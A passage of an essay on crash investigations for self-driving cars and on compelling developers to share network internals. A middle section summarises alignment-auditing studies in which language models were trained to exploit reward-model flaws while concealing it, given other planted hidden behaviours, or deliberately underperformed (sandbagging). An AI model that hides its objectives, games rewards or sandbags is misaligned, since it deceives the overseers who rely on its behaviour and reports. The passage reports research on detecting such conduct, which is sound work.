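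IIHS could get around this for emergency braking because it had a very large number of crashes and could compare cars that had the system with cars that didn't. Drivers switch Autopilot on and off during a journey, so outsiders who know that a car has it still know little about when it was in use. Tesla has detailed records of when it was on. In 2018 Tesla told ABC7 News that NHTSA had found a 40 percent reduction in accident rates with Autopilot, but outsiders can't check such a figure without the mileage behind it, and the average over all crashes could improve even if the record with motorcycles got worse.

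### A blind search for a planted objective

It is hard to tell from real crashes how much the internals would help investigators, because nobody knows the right answer. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its collaborators set up a contest that avoided this problem. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate.

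Language models often learn from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers during training. The organisers wrote documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on these documents, then trained it to exploit many of the flaws and conceal that it was doing so. A user might have noticed chocolate in a strange place, or a number with needless decimals, without realising that the same learned objective produced both. An outsider investigating a car has much the same difficulty tracing odd behaviour to the heuristic that produced it.

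Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and didn't find the objective. This fits the view that internals matter, but with only one team in the restricted group, skill or luck could also explain the result. The contest also doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. The data included documents that described the flaws in plain English, so a team could find much of the answer by searching for it. That kind of search presumably wouldn't work on Tesla's driving videos, which are unlikely to include a document explaining that tail-light spacing is a misleading cue.

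Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents, which can attempt it many times from the same starting point. With chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies interpretability tools and searching the training data as key to success. Single agents tended to fixate on their first idea, which would be just as harmful in a crash investigation. Anthropic had also used this problem while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar one.

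Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Two techniques that don't need access to the internals had revealed relevant information in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples from the original model, but they almost never worked on the new one once it had learned to conceal its objective. Inside the new model, the researchers found a sparse feature that was active when the model exploited the flaws, whether it was recommending films or adding decimals. They did not repeat the contest between teams, so they don't know whether finding this feature would have led anyone to the objective. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so someone who didn't already know the objective might have dismissed it.

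A broader test gives less support for using internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 language models and gave an AI investigator different tools. The investigator identified the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the best tool, which needed no access to internals. That tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped with some models, but two of them provided little benefit on any type of model, and one lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the investigator failed to use it.

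These results conflict with the original contest less than they seem to, because none of the tools in AuditBench searched the training data. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better one might learn more from the same clues. In *Auditing games for sandbagging*, a contest to detect models that deliberately underperform in tests, more access helped only slightly. The team classified one of five models correctly at first, and two once it could also retrain them.

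It is also uncertain how far results from planted behaviours apply to shortcuts that a network learns by accident. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that how researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily tools can find it. Some models that had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car could output only "yes" or "no", even when asked for reasons. Investigators did worse with them than with retrained versions that could still explain themselves. Most driving networks are more like the yes-or-no models, since their main output is a path or a steering command. An outsider can't question them and has to rely on changing the scene.

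### Should developers have to give access?

One reason to compel access is the two-model problem, since examining the internals may distinguish between explanations that fit every recorded crash. A stronger reason is that only the developer can supply the version of the model that was driving when the crash happened. Investigators without legal powers depend on the developer's goodwill, and even official investigators can get into a dispute with the company while they still need its help.

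The NTSB lets companies take part in its investigations in return for technical help, and had called Tesla "extremely cooperative" with vehicle data in earlier cases, according to Mountain View Voice's *Tesla confirms Autopilot was engaged during fatal crash* (2018). But after Huang's fatal crash, Tesla published findings without telling the agency first and made statements suggesting that Huang was at fault. To protect its independence, the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation in April 2018, but this also pushed away the company that best understood the software. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, so it did not depend entirely on Tesla's goodwill. But it can only recommend safety changes, not order them, and by the time of the 2020 meeting Tesla had left one set of recommendations unanswered for 881 days.

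Developers have good reasons to resist sharing the internals. A trained network is a valuable trade secret, and a stolen copy, unlike a stolen blueprint, works immediately. A competitor could see from the training data which situations the company has learned to look for, and driving videos also show people's faces, number plates and homes. Manufacturers can already ask NHTSA to keep even the software version confidential.

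They also have a security argument for secrecy. Someone with the weights can calculate which small changes to a road sign or lane marking would mislead the car, and every car with the same software would be vulnerable. Secrecy reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Rosenzweig and colleagues note that changes attackers design on their own network often work on the closed one too. The researchers relied on the same effect in their search for shortcuts.

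These objections are strong against publishing a network but much weaker against letting a few investigators examine it under a confidentiality order. Courts already handle trade secrets this way, and the joint inspection in the Key Largo case shows that two sides who distrust each other can examine evidence together.

The developer might not even have to hand over the weights. It could preserve the version that crashed and run it on scenes the investigators chose, while they watched. That would be enough to tell the spacing model from the height model, and it would solve the problem of updates. It would be less useful for finding a cue that nobody suspected. The original contest suggests that, for this, investigators should also be able to search the training data and look inside the network, which they could do on the developer's premises without taking copies. In either case, the duty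 to preserve the software would have to begin on the day of the crash, because no court order can recover a version the developer has already deleted.
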